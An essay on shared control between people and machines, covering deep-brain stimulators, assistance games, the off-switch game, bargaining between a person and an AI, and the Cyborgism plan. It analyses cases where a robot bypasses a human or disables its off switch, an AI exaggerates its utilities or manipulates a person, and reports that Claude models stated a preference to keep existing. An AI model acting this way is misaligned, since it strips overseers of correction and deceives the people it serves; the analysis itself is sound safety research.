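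Patients who gained more control over their lives also tended to lose more interest in controlling the stimulator. The correlation was −0.31, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. Neither change was related to how much their movement improved.

These patients seem to have gained control of what they cared about even though they gave up control of the device. Patients may not be as content with an adaptive device, because these stimulators were conventional and the control went to clinicians the patients knew and could talk to. One patient explained that the clinician knew the technology but not how the patient felt, and so needed the patient's input. The patients and clinicians also agreed on the goal. A patient with Parkinson's disease and a neurologist both want less stiffness and tremor, and neither is likely to change their mind.

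### Correcting a mood that the patient endorses

People can disagree about the right target for an implant that adjusts mood. One researcher interviewed by Muñoz and colleagues said that "normal" is easy to define for tremor, because it means having none, but asked how anyone would define it for anxiety or for time spent thinking about order and symmetry. Another imagined a patient saying that a tremor "doesn't represent me", whereas mood and energy are close to the core of who someone is.

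A third described a device with a good biomarker for hypomania, a state of unusually high mood and energy that stimulation can cause. The patient goes to a family wedding and has a great weekend. The device wrongly detects hypomania and reduces the stimulation, and the patient's depression or OCD returns during the celebrations.

In that example the device serves nobody's goal. The patient doesn't want to be hypomanic, the clinician doesn't want to end an ordinary good mood, and both would object if they knew. The device has only the biomarker, which may look the same whether the patient is happy about a cousin's wedding or receiving too much current. This is again a misreading, and a better biomarker or a way for the patient to say "I'm fine" would help.

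Now suppose the device's reading is correct and the patient's mood is elevated. The patient sleeps four hours a night, feels wonderful, and wants to stay that way, but the clinician set the device to prevent this state. When the device reduces the stimulation, the outcome follows the clinician's goal, so at that moment the clinician has goal control and the device carries out that goal. Whether the reduction also serves the patient's goal depends on which of the patient's judgements is treated as their own.

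The patient passes Frankfurt's test because they endorse the mood, but the stimulation may have produced the endorsement too. Christman's test is harder to apply because a hypomanic person may be unable to judge the process that produced the mood. Some of the researchers mentioned patients who don't recognise that their state is harming them. In that case, the device may be protecting what the patient wanted last month and will want again next week, as a diet assistant would by refusing to order the pizza.

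But a clinician could use this argument against any patient who objects. If enjoying a mood is evidence that it is a symptom, the patient can never win the dispute, and their override is useless. Overruling the patient should require some independent sign of harm, such as reckless spending or a sleepless week, beyond a reading that the device has classified as too high.

Muñoz and colleagues suggest that patients and clinicians discuss early on when each of them may intervene, and that the patient could name someone close to them to help with adjustments. If the patient helped to choose the limits while well, a later correction is partly their own decision. It isn't wholly theirs, because nobody can list in advance all the periods of good mood they would want the device to leave alone. *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* (Lavazza, 2018) proposes a legal right that would forbid altering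 someone's mental states without their consent, and the same difficulty would arise there. One researcher doubted whether anybody can properly consent to a treatment that changes from moment to moment.

### Consent to removal after the device has become part of someone

Trials often end with the implant's removal, and participants agree to this before they receive the implant. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, argue that this agreement can lose its authority. They report that in March 2026 China became the first country to approve an implanted BCI for clinical use, which makes the question more pressing. The device helps people with paralysis regain hand function.

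Their argument has three steps. First, someone who consents to removal in advance can't know what it is like to live with the device. Second, living with it may change them, so that they come to depend on it and experience it as part of themselves, as Nicole did with her arm. Third, removing it would harm them in a way they could not have fully appreciated when they consented. Patient R, who had a seizure-prediction implant taken out against her will, described it as losing a part of herself that could never be replaced.

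Zhao and Lin accept that a person can validly agree to the surgery, the research and the planned end of the trial, but they argue that this agreement does not settle the matter years later. They want researchers to periodically ask participants for consent again, and to treat leaving the research and having the device removed as separate decisions. They also want ethics committees to keep reviewing the cases of people who still have implants.

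Research ethics already allows for people who change their minds by giving participants the right to withdraw from a study. That right doesn't obviously help someone who is happy to leave but wants to keep the device, which is why the third proposal matters.

Another reply is that many medical treatments, such as organ transplants, mastectomies and psychiatric treatment, change people in ways they can't foresee, and doctors don't conclude that consent to them expires. Zhao and Lin accept this, and say that a transforming experience isn't enough by itself. Their case rests on a combination of conditions: the device connects directly to the brain, the person has long depended on it and experiences it as part of how they act, and removing it would therefore take away part of their ability to act. This makes the argument more plausible but narrower, since it fits Nicole and Patient R much better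 than Neil, who thought of his implant as a tool, or Patient 4, who ignored his warnings. It is unknown how many people the argument covers.

Merner and colleagues found that within six months of surgery, many patients wanted a different amount of control over their stimulator than they had wanted beforehand. This gives the argument some indirect support. If people can't predict how much control they will want over a stimulator, they may be no better at predicting how they will feel about losing one.

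## Game-theory models of a person and a machine acting as one agent

Patients may not know before surgery how much control over an implant they will want afterwards, so asking people in advance doesn't settle who should control a joint system. Game theory, which studies how parties should act when the outcome depends on what each of them does, offers a more abstract approach. Researchers have used it to work out what a person and a machine would do if both acted as well as possible. In some models, the two share a goal that only the person knows. In others, they have different goals and agree on a single plan that serves both.

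### A goal that only the human knows

In an assistance game, a human and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the game under that name. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers the reward a person is pursuing from their behavior. A robot that adopted this reward as its own after watching someone make coffee every morning would try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's objective is to get the human what the human wants.

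The game consists of:

- S, the set of possible states of the world
- A_H and A_R, the actions available to the human and the robot
- T, the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions
- θ, a hidden parameter that describes what the human wants and doesn't change during the game
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward, which is the same for both
- P₀, the probabilities of the starting states and of the values of θ, which both parties know
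- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

Only the human sees θ at the start. At each step, the human and the robot both see the state, each choose an action, and observe what the other did. The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected total reward.

In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1−θ. The human makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, a human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. Seeing two paperclips, a robot that began with no idea of θ would conclude that it lies between 0.5 and 1, and would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, and the robot takes this to mean that the human has no strong preference,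 the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more. Sharing a reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though nobody programmed them to.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that any such game can be turned into a problem with a single decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both parties can see and gives each of them a rule to follow. The human's rule specifies what to do for each value of θ. In this sense the pair is one agent, only part of which knows θ. A real person and robot have no coordinator, though, and may misread each other's signals.

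The model assumes that the human has goal control, but it doesn't give the human action control or a guaranteed override. Much of the later research examines when the robot would choose to leave these with the human.

### The off-switch game

A machine with almost any fixed goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a machine still has this reason when it is uncertain about its goal. In the game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can bypass the human and act, for example by disabling its off switch; propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

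Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Its expected rewards are:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- deferring to a human who always judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is better because this human presses the switch only when the action would do harm. The robot has the same goal, so it benefits from being stopped in those cases. If a coin toss decided whether the robot went ahead, waiting would lose this benefit and yield only 1.

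Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring then yields

0.6 × (1−e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

This falls to 2 when e reaches 0.4, which is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. If the human errs more often than that, the robot serves the human's goal better by bypassing them. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, a robot that thinks an action is probably good should defer only if the human errs less often than it would. A robot that is 95% sure should defer only if the human is wrong less than one time in 20.

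Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has a fairly good estimate of what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. Under their formula for human error, adults are somewhat more reliable than under a constant error rate e, because mistakes become rarer when more is at stake.

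The human in this game can override the robot only as long as the robot calculates that allowing it is worthwhile, and that calculation can be wrong. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −10 and a blocked one 0. The robot is 95% sure that each action is good, but only 60% are, and the human misjudges one in five. The robot expects 9 from acting and 7.5 from deferring, so it acts. On average it gets 2, when deferring would have given 4. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a similar objection by the researcher Ryan Carey, who showed that a robot with a wrong initial belief about the human's values or rationality can resist correction even in an assistance game.

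Designers could make the robot less certain about what the human wants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many possible actions. They also point out that the human is the robot's only source of information in their model. If the robot had another way to learn what the human wants, it might do better to disable the off switch, learn this, and then decide.

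### What obedience costs

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always obeys with one that infers the human's preferences from all the orders so far and does whatever best satisfies those preferences. The optimal version of the second robot never does worse on average, and it does better if the human sometimes gives a mistaken order. Each order is a noisy clue to what the human wants, so 20 orders together may be a better guide than the latest one.

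The robot can outperform the human only by sometimes disobeying, and in the end it follows only the orders that are right. The more mistakes the human makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what the human wants.

This assumes that the robot's model includes everything the human cares about. In simulations, Milli and colleagues removed some relevant considerations from the model. The robot then obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than one that always followed orders. Adding irrelevant considerations instead made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than one that always followed orders.

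Suppose a dieter orders a salad from an assistant whose model of people includes only the desire for tasty, cheap and quick food. If pizza is better on all three counts, no preference in the model could explain the order, so the assistant would treat it as a slip and send a pizza. The remedy suggested earlier for misreadings, a plain statement of what the person wants, would fail here because the assistant can't represent a desire for healthy food.

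Milli and colleagues suggest a safeguard in which the robot first obeys every order (ten orders in their simulation) and checks whether its model can explain each one. If the model often can't, the robot keeps obeying. They think machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

A robot can be impossible to correct even when its model includes the right goal. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. They could build a shape with both new blocks at the side, or one with a new block at the side and another on top. The human wants both at the side, but the robot starts out 80% sure that the human wants the other shape.

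The human, who wants both blocks at the side, puts the first one there. Someone who wanted the other shape would have been equally likely to put it on top, so this move is twice as likely if the human wants both at the side. The robot's odds against the human's real goal fall from 4:1 to 2:1. It still thinks the other shape is more likely, so it puts the last block on top. If the human had put the first block on top, the shape would already have been wrong. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, the human can't prevent that shape from being built, even though the robot's only goal is to help.

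The problem arises because the robot assumes that people act as if they were alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's alternative robot assumes that people also choose their moves to communicate. Someone who wanted a block on top would have put one there, so this robot infers from a block at the side that both belong at the side. If the human is ideally rational, one move is enough to reveal the goal, whatever the robot believed before. Once the robot knows the goal, the two act as what Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a centralised "hive mind".

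Real people don't always think about the message they are sending. Someone who wanted one block on top but started at the side would get the wrong shape from the new robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot still responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the outcome. That seems right for people who have learned how the robot interprets their actions, but less so for first-time users.

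### When each party knows something the other doesn't

The original off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In their main example, someone asks an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether their computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system. Only the assistant knows which version its code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

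| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks for permission, a person with the old version should refuse, since running the code would yield −1 on average. A person with the new version should agree, since it would yield +2. The expected payoff of always asking is 1.

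The pair does best if the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, which could crash the computer. The expected payoff is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even an assistant with the same goal as a perfectly rational person should sometimes act without asking them.

If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, the person could make every decision and the pair would get 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one party knows everything the other knows, the pair loses nothing by letting that party decide. This is an argument for giving control to the better-informed party, whether that is the person or the machine.

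Between those extremes, the results are less intuitive because giving the human more information, giving the machine less, or letting them exchange a limited amount can each cause the machine to defer less often. With split-brain patients, a better connection seemed to reduce conflict between two controllers with mostly the same interests. In this setting, a better connection never lowers the payoff the two can achieve together, but it can weaken the human's override.

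One response is to stop relying on a shared goal to make the machine defer. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the machine a small set of separate utilities, including one that depends on whether the off switch still works, and proves that these are enough to make it accept correction in an adapted version of the game. But in the file example, an assistant that always asked would give up 0.75 of expected payoff each time so that the person could decide.

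### From toy problems to working assistants

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) solved one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Their assistant helps a player build a house in a version of Minecraft, but only the player can see the plan of the house. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the plan and the player's next moves, then searches through possible sequences of actions for the most useful one.

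With a simulated player, the new assistant built about 26% of each house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built only about 3%. Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. When a player removed one or two wrong blocks, the new assistant often removed other wrong blocks itself.

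This is better evidence of human control over the goal than the brain–computer interface copilot's success rates, although the researchers set the goal in both cases. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistant on houses it had never seen, so it had to infer the details from the player. It could still have guessed some features from its general knowledge of houses, and nobody tested it with a player who wanted something unlike a house.

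In an earlier attempt to make learning easier, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded an assistant only for its own correct blocks, not the player's. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the player from acting so it could place the blocks itself. Both would still be trying to build the same house, but they would be competing for action control.

The assistant also needs a realistic model of people. Laidlaw and colleagues found that simulated players who only maximised reward built much faster than real players and poorly predicted what real players would do. The best simulated players combined planning with imitation of human play. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies people and assistants who both learn over many rounds. Its methods guarantee roughly 63% of the reward that the best joint strategy in hindsight would have earned,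 minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round over time.

Assistants based on language models can ask people what they mean, but questions take time. In the off-switch example, deferring to a perfect judge gains 4, so deferring isn't worthwhile if taking up the human's attention loses more than 4. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that makes this comparison. It lists possible intentions, estimates how much an answer would improve its next action, and asks only if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

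On household planning tasks, the new assistant satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences. An assistant trained specifically to ask questions asked about five times as many but satisfied 44%. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, the new assistant often acted first instead of asking. Ordinary reasoning models were worse at choosing between asking and acting, and asked for fewer clarifications the longer they reasoned. The users were themselves language models, so the tests may overstate or understate how annoying real people would find the questions.

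### One plan for two goals

All these models assume that the machine wants what the human wants. Suppose instead that a dieter wants to lose weight and the diet assistant wants to sell meals. They could still act as one agent if they agreed on what that agent should maximise. The economist John Harsanyi proposed giving each party's utility a fixed weight and adding them together:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

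If the parties have the same beliefs, choosing actions this way makes the plan Pareto-optimal, which means that no other plan would be better for one party without being worse for the other. Conversely, every Pareto-optimal plan maximises such a sum for some pair of weights. With some invented numbers, dinner might look like this:

| Dinner | Value to the dieter | Value to the assistant | Sum with equal weights |
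|---|---|---|---|
| Homemade salad | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Healthy meal, delivered | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Pizza, delivered | 0 | 10 | 5 |

With equal weights, the joint agent orders the healthy meal, which is neither party's first choice. It makes a salad if the dieter's weight is 0.8 and orders pizza if the assistant's is 0.8. The weights measure each party's degree of goal control.

Averaging the steering commands of a driver and an automated system could send a car straight into an obstacle if one steers left and the other right. A joint agent that instead adds their utilities for each outcome will pass the obstacle on one side or the other, because a collision has the lowest utility for both.

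### Shifting weight to the better predictor

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that fixed weights are no longer enough when parties who want different things also expect different things. In its example, which also appears in *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour.

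Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives all of it to Alice when it looks red and all of it to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet on the colour. A robot with fixed weights can't follow this plan, because it would divide the cake the same way whatever colour it saw. With weights that add up to 1, it would always split the cake if Alice's weight were between one-third and two-thirds, and always give her everything if her weight were higher.

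Critch's theorem describes every Pareto-optimal plan for parties like these. Under such a plan, the machine uses each party's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that party. It also multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that party assigned to what the machine has since observed. The party that predicts better therefore gains influence over the machine's goals as well as its expectations.

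Suppose two parties start with equal weights and five events occur, each of which one party had given a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.6. The first party's share of the weight is now

0.9⁵ / (0.9⁵ + 0.6⁵) = 0.590 / (0.590 + 0.078) ≈ 0.88

The first party has about 88% of the weight, although the second party also thought each event more likely than not. If the machine were dividing a cake between them at this point, it would give the first party all of it, because that party's weight is above two-thirds. Two events would have been enough to pass that threshold, and after ten the first party would have about 98% of the weight.

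Each party accepts this plan as a bet it expects to win, although they can't both be right. If they had the same beliefs, the weights would never change, and Critch's rule would reduce to Harsanyi's.

### Applying the theorem to a human and an AI

Critch's theorem concerns two principals who share a machine. He and Russell give the examples of nations that jointly deploy a powerful AI system and a family with domestic robots. The machine in these examples has no interests of its own. If a human and an AI merged, the AI would be one of the principals, and the joint system would be the machine they share.

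For the theorem to apply, the AI must have preferences and beliefs stable enough to write down as utilities and probabilities. Both parties must know the agreed plan and each other's beliefs, and must have stopped changing their minds in response to each other. The joint system must also carry out the plan faithfully, which is harder to guarantee in a merger than with a shared robot because the two parties to the bargain make up the system. A person can't recalculate the weights after every event, so the AI would probably do it, and the person would have to trust the other party to the bargain to do it correctly.

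The requirement about beliefs also affects whether the human loses influence over the goals. Someone who thinks the AI predicts better than they do should adopt its predictions before making the bargain. The two then have no disagreement to bet on, so the human's weight stays the same. If the human insists on their own predictions and is wrong, their weight falls.

Critch suggests that if a person's mind worked in roughly this way, a shift of weight from one set of goals to another might feel to them like "finding an answer" to a moral question. The human in a merged system might then experience a loss of control over goals as a change of mind.

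### A fixed human goal

Both approaches take the human's goal as given. In an assistance game, θ is fixed from the start and the human knows it. But a dieter may want to lose weight on Monday and want pizza on Friday, and it isn't obvious which of these is θ. One could define θ to cover the whole week, including how much an occasional pizza matters, but few people could state such a preference, and many find out what they want only by trying things. A machine might also change the person's goal, perhaps to one that is easier to satisfy.

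Critch's weights don't solve this problem, because they change how much each party's utility counts but leave the utility itself as it was when the parties made the agreement. If the dieter later decides that body weight doesn't matter, a joint agent that kept to the plan would keep pursuing the old goal, much as a stimulator stays within limits that a patient agreed to months earlier.

### Honest reporting

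In an assistance game, neither party gains by deceiving the other about the goal, because they share the reward. If their goals differ, each has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the diet assistant doubles its figures and reports that the salad, the healthy meal and the pizza are worth 0, 12 and 20 to it. With equal weights, the sums become 5, 9.5 and 10, and the pizza wins. The dieter can exaggerate too, in which case the outcome depends on who does it more convincingly.

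Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, studied a related problem in which one robot serves several people with different preferences. Each person first shows the robot what they like by choosing among some options, so anyone who misleads it has to accept a worse option for a while. They explored how far this reduces the incentive to mislead. A dieter who had to eat what they claimed to love would exaggerate less. An AI that only has to report a number makes no such sacrifice, so its claims need some other check.

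Honest predictions can also cause trouble if one party can make them come true. Suppose the assistant predicts that the dieter will order pizza, then shows them pictures of pizza until they do. The assistant would get more weight in the shared machine's decisions for having been right. Critch's formula accounts for the shared machine's influence on events, but not for what the principals do on their own. He and Russell leave for future work the case in which principals keep some active control.

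### Bargaining power after the merger

A plan can be Pareto-optimal and still give one party nothing. Critch notes that maximising one party's utility with no regard for the other's meets the definition. The ability to refuse protects each party, and that ability depends on how well they would do without an agreement.

Suppose a person and an AI can produce 10 units of value together, while the person alone would get 4 and the AI alone 2. If they split the gain from cooperating equally, the person gets 6 and the AI gets 4. Five years later, the person has forgotten how to do much of the work, and the AI has learned from the person. Alone, the person would now get 1 and the AI 5. The total is still 10, but if they split the gain equally again, the person would get 3 and the AI 7.

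The original agreement protects the person only if something holds the AI to it. Critch and Russell make a similar point about contracts that settle bets, which help only if the parties are still willing to honour them once the outcome is known. After the cake turns out to be red, Bob has good reason to ask for half. Two nations that share a machine may still be able to enforce a deal through courts, allies or armies. A person who has merged with an AI may have only the threat to leave. That threat weakens as they come to depend on the AI, and an AI with different goals might be better off without them.

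## Cyborgism: a plan to couple researchers to language models without goals

In *Cyborgism* (2023), Nicholas Kees Dupuis and a researcher who writes as Janus proposed coupling people to language models that have no goals, so a person would not have to bargain with them. They wanted to speed up research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They also wanted to avoid helping anyone build autonomous agents, because they expected such agents to take control of the future from humanity unless people coordinated to prevent it. Their "cyborg" is a person who works so closely with a language model that the two think as one system, in which "the human is the only one steering". Cyborgism requires the model to lack autonomy, which Hernández-Orallo and Vold had already treated as crucial for a tool to extend a person.

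### A model that only continues text

The plan depends on base models, which are language models trained only to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. A base model assigns a probability to each word or part of a word that could come next. A program picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the text so far is the first half of a murder mystery, repeating these steps continues the story.

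*Janus' Simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why one might say that a base model has no goals. A person who had to predict the text of a manuscript as accurately as possible might phone a librarian at Oxford and ask what was in it. A base model predicts text but doesn't look for ways to predict it better, even if it could explain how to phone a librarian.

Dupuis and Janus argue that an agent's preferences tend to bring it back on course after a disturbance, whereas a small change to a base model's prompt can send the text somewhere completely different, with nothing to bring it back. They compare prompting a base model to rolling a ball over uneven ground, since the ball follows the laws of physics but isn't trying to get anywhere. They allow that a model may use some of its computation on words further ahead, making its prediction of the next word less accurate,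 but they think it is still predicting those later words, not trying to bring them about.

This makes a base model a poor assistant. It loses track of long documents, lacks information about the current date, and predicts more mistakes after it makes one. AI companies correct these faults with further training, but Dupuis and Janus wanted to leave the model as it was and have a person supply what it lacked. They also saw advantages in its unpredictability, since someone who needs one very good idea can tolerate many bad ones.

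### Steering by selection

The plan's main example of a suitable tool is Loom, a writing interface that Janus built. It displays a text as a tree. From any point, the user can generate several continuations, follow one, go back and try another, and prune bad branches. Using Loom also teaches people what a model tends to produce from a given opening, so they get better at steering the model.

Janus usually generated a paragraph or less at a time, with fewer than five continuations on average but about 100 when nothing was good enough. The largest tree was about 10,000 pages long, and its longest branch was about 300. Janus wrote very little of this, often just half a sentence or a single word, but still reported surprisingly precise control.

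That is plausible because someone who picks one of five continuations for each of 100 paragraphs is choosing among 5¹⁰⁰ possible texts, or roughly 10⁷⁰. The model writes nearly every word, but the person can discard any of the text and decides what the model continues from. If the plan works, the person therefore has goal control and an easy override, and shares action control with the model.

By Janus's own account, before Loom existed, Janus was using GPT-3 through a text-adventure game and wanted an interface that would show several continuations at once and save them as a tree. Then a character in one of the generated stories interrupted a fight scene to describe a "Loom of Time". Janus steered another character into asking about it, and one branch produced an operating manual. The manual put into words what Janus had been half thinking, but Janus had not chosen its format or the story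 around it. Janus wanted a better interface from the start, but much of the content of that wish seems to have come from the model.

Janus also almost always expected a text's purpose to change during the writing. This is normal for writers, but it makes goal control harder to judge, because the finished text may match what the person wants by then rather than what they wanted at the start.

### Ten continuations that lean one way

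A researcher might use Loom to think about whether her laboratory should release a new model. She generates ten continuations, which differ in tone and examples but all argue for release. She picks the best written one, which makes the next ten even more likely to argue for release. After 20 paragraphs, she has selected one of 10²⁰ possible texts without ever choosing whether it should argue for release.

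Selection can act on "any properties that vary across completions", as Janus puts it, but only on those. If one continuation in 100 would have argued against release, the chance that ten include at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. She would need about 300 continuations to have a 95% chance of seeing one, and reading them would take most of the day. Typing "The case against release is" and letting the model continue would be much quicker, but she has to notice first that something is missing, and ten lively, varied paragraphs make that harder.

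The model in this example doesn't need a goal to produce the lean, which could come from her own opening paragraph or from the writing the model learned to predict. A commenter on *Cyborgism* gave the example of a model that writes "Men are doctors; women are nurses" without being asked to play a role. Dupuis and Janus had described the training that removes such output mainly as a way for companies to avoid bad headlines. The commenter replied that the output shows a fault in the model's picture of the world, and that a researcher should want to fix it too.

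The contrast between agents and base models suggests a way to test where the lean towards release comes from. The researcher can write an opening that argues against release and read the continuations. If they also argue against release, the lean came from the earlier text. If they keep returning to release regardless of the opening, the model is reliably steering towards a conclusion and has a goal in the sense that matters for control.

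Another commenter was enthusiastic about the plan but thought it false to say without qualification that the human does the steering. The commenter argued that the model also steers as it writes its part of the text, and that the characters it simulates can seem to pursue goals. For example, a base model continuing a conversation with a salesman will produce sales talk. If the researcher asks the salesman for advice, she gets advice that serves a goal, even if the model underneath has none. The commenter still expected cyborgism to increase people's control for a decade or more, but wanted researchers to test that hunch.

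### Who controls the cyborg

In the same discussion, the AI researcher David Krueger said the most fundamental objection to becoming a cyborg is that we don't know how to tell whether a person retains control over the cyborg they become part of. Dupuis and Janus had already conceded a significant risk of building systems in which the human is not the source of agency, partly because nobody has made the relevant intuitions about agency precise.

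Krueger thought that someone who became a cyborg without understanding what they were doing would end up in control, under the control of the machine part, or somewhere in between. He thought only the first outcome was likely to be aligned enough. Someone replying in the thread disputed the third outcome and suggested that failure would look less like a power struggle or weakness of will than like "an emergent goal structure that wasn't really present in either part".

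A warning from a user called Flipnash shows how this might begin. Flipnash had used a similar branching method and found that the barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text disappeared, much as a player stops noticing the controller in a video game. Flipnash warned that language models continue negative thinking, and that a user can get stuck on such a branch and despair. This can happen even though neither the user nor the model has despair as a goal. A gloomy paragraph makes more gloomy ones likelier, and reading them makes the user gloomier, which affects what they write and select next.

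As with the hiring committee and its biased software, this is only a side effect, not a goal of the pair, unless they keep returning to it after a correction. To test this, the user could go back to a cheerful paragraph from an hour earlier, start again from there, and see whether the text ends up in the same place. Watching for disagreements wouldn't reveal such a goal, because the user and the model may not disagree.

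Loom has one advantage over Otto's notebook, which held the only record of how it had influenced him. If the user keeps the whole tree, a colleague can see which branches the user was offered and which they chose. Janus, who had experienced the same loss of a barrier and had designed interfaces to encourage it, found that seeing several continuations at once also weakened their emotional effect, because it was a reminder that any one of them was arbitrary. That helps only when the continuations differ, so it wouldn't have helped the researcher with ten arguments for release.

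The person who proposed the emergent-goal outcome was fairly optimistic. They thought aligning a cyborg was in many ways easier than aligning an AI, because a cyborg without agentic parts can do damage only at human speed, and because people have long experience of technologies that influence thought. The proposer expected human psychology to be the harder part.

### After companies trained the models as agents

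Most people now use models that companies have trained to follow instructions and carry out long tasks as agents. Dupuis and Janus warned that such training gradually makes a model more goal-directed and narrows what a user can get from it, and Janus worked almost exclusively with base models for that reason. *Janus' Simulators* likewise argues that a pure predictor may be nothing to worry about, but that further training can produce a simulated agent with misaligned goals.

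Dupuis and Janus also foresaw why people would want agents anyway. Giving a tool a little goal-directed behaviour often makes it much more useful. A missile's designers can improve its shape and its aiming system, but they can't predict the wind, so at some point the best improvement is a computer that steers the missile in flight. The human in a cyborg is also slow. A commenter pointed out that if a model can take over half of a job, the work can go at most twice as fast, however fast the model is, and if it can take over 90%, at most ten times as fast. A laboratory in a hurry therefore has a strong reason to automate the human's choices too. Dupuis and Janus feared that people would collect records of cyborgs' choices and use them to do this.

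Some of their longer-term ideas could weaken the condition. They suggested training personal models on a user's data and feedback, to bring the two more "in sync". The usual reassurance about base models is that their predictions never affect what they later learn from, but a commenter noted that this may not apply to personal models. A model trained on which paragraphs a user selects could learn to write paragraphs the user will select, whether or not they help with the user's research.

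Work on the plan continued for a while. *The Compleat Cybornaut*, an introduction from 2023, mentions research on it in that year's AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, two training programmes. LessWrong's *Cyborgism* index also lists *Pantheon Interface*, a later post by Dupuis and Sofia Vanhanen. In 2025 Janus co-founded Anima Labs, a research institute. Among other things, it studies which goals are intrinsic to language models and which arise from their circumstances, whereas the plan had assumed that the model had no goals.

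Two of its findings bear on whether anyone could still carry out the 2023 plan. Anima Labs interviewed 14 of Anthropic's Claude models about their own retirement, and all the current ones expressed a preference for continuing to exist. These models have been trained beyond the base stage, so the finding doesn't contradict the claim about base models. A stated preference also doesn't necessarily affect how a model drafts a paragraph about something else. But it makes such a model a doubtful choice for a system in which only the human is supposed to have preferences.

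The other finding, from Anima Labs, is that base models in four open families have internal representations of wants and fears even before the training that turns a model into an assistant. This is not strong evidence that the models have goals, because a model needs some representation of what a character wants in order to predict what the character will do, just as a novelist can understand a murderer's motive without sharing it. But the finding does mean that later training doesn't have to create wants from nothing.

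Removing the assistant's character to recover a goal-free predictor might also be difficult. In *A Conversation with Anima Labs* (2026), co-founder Antra Tessera argues that a model uses the same circuits to represent itself as a predictor and as a character. She also describes unresolved desires and conflicts building up inside a model and shaping its behaviour. Her account relies heavily on models' self-reports, whose reliability is still disputed. A researcher can still choose an open base model and test it with opposed openings, which seems a better way to find out whether it is goal-free than relying on the name "base model".

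### Planning without wanting

A weaker condition might be easier to meet. *Decomposing Agency*, an essay that owencb posted on LessWrong in 2024, divides agency into four functions: having goals, understanding the situation, planning, and being able to act. A person has all four, but the essay gives several everyday examples in which different systems supply them.

| Arrangement | Supplied by the one being served | Supplied by the helper |
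|---|---|---|
| A coach advises a client | Goals, understanding of the situation, action | Planning |
| A board directs a company | Goals, action | Understanding of the situation, planning |
| An employee builds a website to a brief | Goals, the wider understanding, the choice of task | Action, and the planning it requires |
| A doctor treats a patient in a coma | Goals | Everything else |

Each helper in the table does more than the one above it, but the goals always come from the other party. On this analysis, the researcher could use a model that plans very well, as long as it plans for her goals. Cyborgism also requires the human to steer along the way. People can separate planning from wanting to some extent. For example, a homeowner can work out how to burgle their own house to choose better locks.

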